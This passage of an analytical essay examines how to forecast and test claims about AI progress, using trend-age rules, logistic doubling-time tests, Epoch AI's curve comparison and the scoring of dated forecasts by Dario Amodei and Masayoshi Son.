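With the highest published estimate of algorithmic progress, the fourfold gain is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues have reasons to expect a lower product. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and staff time is only one part of research. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would reduce the first term. But AI's contribution per ECI point seems to be rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

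A product below 1 can still make a large difference. If the product is 0.56, each improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 0.56 times as large, which leads to another 0.56 times as large as that, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original improvement.

The effect could also weaken as the easy improvements run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. Results from the public contest on which METR tested its expenditure horizon are consistent with this. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made the contest's small language model train 33 times as fast. When METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version, the models improved it only a little.

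### Using the age of a trend

Forecasters know a good deal about chips and money, but much less about why larger models work better or how often researchers will find new methods. Erdil combines both kinds of knowledge to estimate the chance of human-level AI by 2030. He assumes that discovering algorithms as good as the brain's takes somewhere between the computing people have used so far, about 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and 10^45 operations, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. He treats each order of magnitude in that range as equally likely. A thousandfold increase in computing by 2030 would cover 3 of the 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of 16–20%. Erdil halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then argues that the true chance is higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing.

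For a trend whose causes are almost entirely unknown, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, according to which a process will last about as long again as it already has. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived a version of this rule by assuming that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in a trend's life. If a fraction f of that life has passed, the remaining time is (1 − f)/f times the trend's age. This is more than y times the age whenever f is below 1/(1 + y), so

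P(remaining > y × age) = 1/(1 + y)

Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. The rule gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2.7 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

For a trend that began in 2019 and is now seven years old, the median remaining time is seven years. (Alexander calls this the average, but the average under this rule is infinite.) The chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The 90% range runs from a nineteenth of the trend's age to nineteen times its age, or about four months to 133 years. These estimates change considerably with the starting date.

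| Starting date | Age in years | Chance of ending within two years | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, when horizons began growing faster | 2 | 50% | 5 weeks to 38 years |
| 2019, the start of METR's series | 7 | 22% | 4 months to 133 years |
| 2010, the start of the series on training computation | 16 | 11% | 10 months to 304 years |
| 1956, the workshop that gave AI its name | 70 | 3% | 3.7 years to 1,330 years |

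These dates belong to different trends. AI research could continue for decades after horizons stop doubling every four months. Alexander proposes counting from the last time the trend changed shape. For METR's horizons that would arguably be 2024, which gives an even chance of another change within two years. That change could be a slowdown or a further acceleration, because the rule doesn't predict a direction.

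Critics can also object that people don't look at a trend at a random moment. If the number of discussions about AI doubles every year, half of the discussions during the trend will take place in its final year. Someone who treats their own discussion as a random one should then give a median estimate of one more year instead of seven. A defender can reply that treating the discussion as random also needs a justification, and that Alexander offers the rule only as a default for people who don't trust any model of the causes.

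Alexander uses that default to shift the burden of proof to anyone who says that AI will stop short of some alarming level. They must either present a model of the causes or explain why Lindy's law doesn't apply. That seems fair, but the same demand applies to anyone who confidently expects the trend to last another ten years, because Gott's rule gives a seven-year-old trend only a 41% chance of lasting that long.

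## Turning a claim into a test

Anyone who says AI has reached a certain fraction of its ceiling is also predicting how it will grow. On a logistic curve, growth slows in a fixed pattern as the quantity approaches its ceiling, so "10%" and "past the midpoint" each imply a particular amount of slowing. Later results can show whether that slowing happened.

### The doubling-time test

A logistic curve's growth rate, r(1 − p), falls as p, the fraction of the ceiling reached, rises. If T₀ is the doubling time at the start, the doubling time at fraction p is therefore

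T = T₀ / (1 − p)

and the growth left before the ceiling is 1/p.

| Fraction of the ceiling | Growth left | Doubling time compared with its early value | If the early value was 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 times | 1.01 times | 4.04 months |
| 10% | 10 times | 1.11 times | 4.4 months |
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times | 8 months |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 10 times | 40 months |

The 40 months in the last row only expresses a growth rate, since a quantity at 90% of its ceiling will never double again.

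Rearranging the formula gives p = 1 − T₀/T. If the curve is logistic and the doubling time has lengthened from four months to five, the quantity is at 20% of its ceiling.

METR's time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. These doubling times would make p equal to 1 − 196/89, or −120%, which is impossible. Doubling times on a logistic curve can only get longer, so a single logistic curve can't describe the whole series, unless the choice of tasks produced the speed-up, as Lewis suspects it partly did.

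Someone who thinks AI is late on an S-curve can start a new curve in 2024, but then has to give its early doubling time. If the doubling time started at three months and is now four, the horizon has reached 25% of its ceiling. If it has been four months from the start, the horizon is still near the bottom of the curve.

### What a year of results can refute

Suppose a time horizon currently doubles every four months. If growth stayed exponential, it would be eight times as long in a year. The table shows the forecast from a logistic curve with the same current growth rate, and how long the two forecasts take to differ by a factor of two.

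| Claimed position today | Growth over the next year | Months until the forecasts differ twofold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the ceiling | 7.6 times | 27 |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 15 |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 8 |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 5 |

METR's estimate of the time horizon of a single recent model, such as Claude Opus 4.5, has a margin of error of roughly a factor of two. A year is therefore long enough to refute a claim that the horizon is at 50% or 90% of its ceiling, but usually too short to refute a claim that it is at 1% or 10%. A year is also too short to show which of the 1% and 10% claims is right, because they imply such similar growth.

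Measuring the doubling time directly takes more than two models. If the true doubling time is four months, and METR tests two models released a year apart with errors as large as those for Opus 4.5, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 2.7 and 7.9 months. The upper end is almost the doubling time given for the midpoint of the curve in the table before last.

It is often simpler to test a claim by looking at the growth left. Someone who puts progress at 50% of full potential implies that the horizon will never exceed twice its present length, so a model with a horizon clearly longer than that would refute them, whatever the doubling time. The June 2025 inflection date from Ge and colleagues was a claim of this sort, so new models could overturn it within a year.

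Confirming a position is harder, because a shortage of chips or a pause in training could lengthen the doubling time for a while, and a new method could then shorten it again. If someone says only that AI will level off eventually, or that it has reached 1% of a potential they don't define, no result could ever refute them.

### Rules for a fair test

Both sides should agree on the metric, the tasks, the rival curves and the scoring rule before the results come in, because any one of these choices can change who wins. They should then score only models released after the agreement.

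A test based on time horizon should specify the success rate. The horizon of OpenAI's agents more than doubled at 50% success but hardly changed at 80%, so two people who had bet against each other on "the time horizon" could both have claimed to win. The test should also name the version of the task suite, since METR's change of suite alone raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 56%. Finally, the agreement should say what happens if the best models become too capable for the suite to measure, as they did in 2026.

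Each rival curve should come with numbers. "AI is on an S-curve" is consistent with almost any result over the next few years, while "the horizon now doubles every four months and is at 50% of its ceiling" implies a specific horizon for each month.

The scoring rule is the easiest part to overlook. Suppose the horizon is now 12 hours. For next year, the exponential forecast is 96 hours, the forecast from the midpoint of an S-curve is 24 hours, and the actual result is 55 hours. The S-curve forecast is closer in hours, since it misses by 31 and the exponential misses by 41. But the exponential is closer in ratios, because it is too high by a factor of 1.7 while the S-curve is too low by a factor of 2.3. The two rules disagree for any result between 48 and 60 hours, so a person who picks the rule after seeing such a result can decide which forecast wins. Ratios are the better choice here because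 the two sides disagree about growth factors.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI followed several of these rules in its study of whether AI capabilities had accelerated. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, the set of machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each of these four measures, from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, the fastest, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Because the METR measure is logarithmic, a straight line on it means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially.

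The researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. For the METR data, they first fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and compared its predictions with the later models' results. They then added the next model, refitted the curve and repeated the comparison, continuing through the series. This form of cross-validation stops a flexible curve from ranking well just because it can bend to pass near every known point. The researchers chose in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months.

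They also varied which models they included. One version of the data had only models that set a new record, and another had the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions held in all four versions they tried.

On three of the four measures, progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single line fit best. Epoch suggests this may be because models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and companies haven't trained them for that situation. But the study had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed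 a change.

Epoch warns that it can't pin down the growth rate. When its researchers left out single data points to see whether the best-fitting curve changed, several accelerating curves stayed close to the best one on each measure. Curves that are nearly equal over six months can be far apart later. For example, a horizon that doubles every four months will eventually fall far behind one that starts at the same pace but whose growth rate doubles every year.

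| Time from now | Steady growth | Growth rate doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 3.5 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 20 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 8,100 times |

The gap at six months is well inside METR's margin of error. A curve that predicts better at six months may still predict 2028 poorly.

None of Epoch's eight curves has a ceiling, so the study provides evidence about whether progress sped up, but hardly any about whether it is approaching a limit. The researchers would have to add a logistic curve to test that.

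Cross-validation keeps later results out of the fit, but unlike real forecasters, the researchers had already seen those results when they chose the eight curves. Nobody fitting METR's data in January 2024 would have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because OpenAI hadn't released one yet.

New models don't have this problem, and GPT-6 Astra has since provided a small check. It scored 167 on the ECI, close to the 166 implied by the upper end of Epoch's recent trend and well above the 160 implied by the slower pace between GPT-4 and o1. That favours the faster line, but one model's score isn't enough to distinguish a straight line from a gently accelerating curve.

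### How some dated forecasts have fared

Amodei has made unusually many forecasts with dates. In 2023 he told Patel that within three years it would be hard to tell an AI system from a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed in 2026 that this had come true, but said he felt unsatisfied, because he had wrongly assumed that a system that good at conversation would also automate large parts of office work.

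In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of lines of code within three to six months. He now says that this happened at Anthropic and at many of its customers, "at least at some places". As he recalls it, the forecast didn't specify whose code he meant, so it could be right about his company and wrong about the industry. He also calls it a "very weak criterion", and complains that people heard him say that companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He places several steps between the two:

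1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them.
2. AI does 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, including testing and setting up computers, then all of today's tasks.
3. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

To score a forecast, we need to know which step it refers to. Patel pointed out that if we count lines of code, compilers, which translate human-written code into machine instructions, could already be credited with writing all of the world's software.

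Amodei's best-known forecast has not been resolved yet. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expected powerful AI in 2026 or perhaps 2027. He says he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two, so nobody can mark the forecast wrong before about 2029. By his own account, his record so far seems better for technology than for economics. He told Patel that the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two. But ECO's *Estamos a utilizar apenas 10% do valor potencial da IA nas empresas* (2026) reports that the speed of AI's effect on business surprised him.

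The forecasts of Masayoshi Son, founder of the technology investor SoftBank, are harder to score. Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, reported that Son expected a computer with 1,000 times the average person's IQ within 30 years, but such a multiple has no meaning on an IQ scale. According to the journalist Silverman, Son spoke in October 2023 of a factor of 10,000 within 20 years. By June 2024, Son had moved the date to 2035, according to AI News (2024).

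The comparison also changes from report to report. Fortune (2024) describes AI 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person on the planet, while DealStreetAsia's *SoftBank's Son calls talk of a bubble an 'insult to AI'* describes it as 10,000 times smarter than "a human". Those could be very different levels. Son's claim is better left out of any scorecard until someone produces his own words, with a unit.

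### Amodei's "near the end of the exponential"

By the "end", Amodei means his country of geniuses in a data centre. Late in the interview, he says that the exponential will continue past that point and that models will keep getting smarter. He describes "distinguished points on the exponential", such as a level of ability that gives one country a large military advantage. But he expects extra intelligence to become less valuable at some stage. He suggests that once AI has solved human biology, a smarter model might add only the ability to do more obscure mathematics.

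The doubling-time test therefore doesn't test the main claim, which is about when AI will reach a certain level. Testing that claim requires a clear endpoint, but not a zero point or a unit. Patel read out a description, which Amodei traced to *Machines of Loving Grace*, of a system that can use any computer interface people use for digital work, matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners intellectually, and can interact with the physical world. Mid-February 2026 is close enough for the starting date, since Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's remarks about "ruinous" overspending on 14 February.

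Amodei's criterion is that "we would know it", and so would everyone in Washington. The disagreement over whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI showed that this criterion isn't much use.

Patel proposed a better test, based on the video editors he employs, who spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. He asked when he would have no preference between a human editor who had worked for him for six months and an AI that had done the same. Amodei guessed one to three years, but called this "more like a 50/50 thing". He was much surer about software engineering, where he expected AI to do the whole job within one or two years, including setting the technical direction and understanding the context of the problem, unless something like an invasion of Taiwan prevented it.

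The most charitable testable version of the claim is that AI will be able to do a software engineer's entire job by February 2028, and has an even chance of being able to do a video editor's by February 2029. To test the first part, several companies could choose real engineering projects in advance and assign them at random to engineers or to AI systems working without human help. Reviewers would judge the results without knowing which group had produced them. If the AI systems still failed clearly more often than the engineers in February 2028, that would count heavily against Amodei's prediction, because he expressed so little doubt about it.

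The outcome isn't obvious. If OpenAI's agents keep improving their odds on four-to-eight-hour research tasks as fast as they did between March and October 2026, they will succeed at about 90% of them by February 2028. But a whole job also includes projects that last for months.

The forecast about video editors has to be scored differently, because a single outcome can't refute a 50% probability. A common method, in which lower scores are better, is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

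| Forecast for February 2029 | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A sceptic, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

If no such system exists by then, the sceptic will have scored better, but Amodei won't have scored terribly or need to change his mind much. He also put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%, and later in the conversation at 95% or 99%. If his even odds for the first three years also apply to that forecast, a miss would still leave him at 80% for the remaining seven, since (90 − 50)/(100 − 50) is 0.8. His ten-year forecast risks a larger penalty, 0.81 if it fails, but nobody can count it as a miss until 2036.

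The doubling-time test applies to his other prediction, that the exponential continues past human level. If horizons or a similar measure took longer and longer to double after AI reached the level he describes, while chips and money were still plentiful, he would be wrong about the exponential even if he was right about the date.

### Amodei's "5% or 10%" of potential value

At a Salesforce conference on 15 September 2026, Amodei gave a percentage that sounds like a position on a curve. Infobae has the fullest wording, in Spanish translation. Amodei said that even if AI development froze in its current state, people would be using perhaps only 5% to 10% of the technology's potential value. TechRadar's *We're going through a new industrial revolution* also reports the remark about a freeze and quotes him as saying "there's so much diffusion left".

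The claim is about the use of existing models, and it implies that people could get 10 to 20 times as much value from them without any technical progress. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s Huang Shuns Need For AI Safety Regulations* soon changed this to businesses using 5% to 10% of AI's "true capability". A reader could easily shorten that to "AI is at 5% of its capability", which Amodei didn't say and probably doesn't believe.

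The statement has a date and an endpoint, full use of the models of September 2026, but it has no unit, and nobody has measured the endpoint. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* that Anthropic puts the market it could sell to at $30 trillion, nearly the size of the US economy. If that were the potential value, people would already be getting $1.5–3 trillion a year from AI. But in February Amodei had described a slow scenario in which revenue reached only the low hundreds of billions by 2028, so most of the $1.5–3 trillion would have to be benefits that users don't pay for. The $30 trillion probably also includes sales of future models, which his statement rules out. If people were getting $300 billion a year instead, the potential would be $3–6 trillion, which would also fit his statement.

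One can test the claim without knowing the total by splitting the missing value into two parts. Some of it would come from new users. Amodei thinks few people yet know what these systems can do. The rest would come from current users doing more. His example was an Anthropic executive who has a model go through the company's sales records to find the deals the company is most likely to lose.

Suppose that a quarter of the people who could benefit from AI already use it. If the rest started using it and gained as much as present users do, the total value would be about four times as large. Amodei's figure implies an increase of 10 to 20 times, so each user would also have to get 2.5 to 5 times as much value as now.

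A trial could measure that second factor. Researchers would use one unchanged model from September 2026, ideally one that anyone can download, since companies withdraw their older models. They would choose firms at random from a group that already uses AI and give them everything adoption is supposed to need, such as staff training, security permissions and connections to the firm's data. After two years, they would compare the money gained per user with the gain at the start.

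| Gain per user after full adoption | Total potential, compared with today | Share in use today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6 times | 17% |
| 3 times | 12 times | 8% |
| 5 times | 20 times | 5% |

A result like the first row would count against Amodei. It would also support Patel's suspicion that people blame slow adoption when the models can't do the work, because these firms would have had all the help they could want. The firms that weren't chosen are needed for comparison, since wages and prices may change over two years for reasons unrelated to AI.

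The test must use the same model throughout. Suppose that over a year AI's value in use rose from $7 to $14 for every $100 of today's potential, while better models raised that potential to $300. The share in use would fall from 7% to less than 5%, even though people were getting twice as much out of AI.
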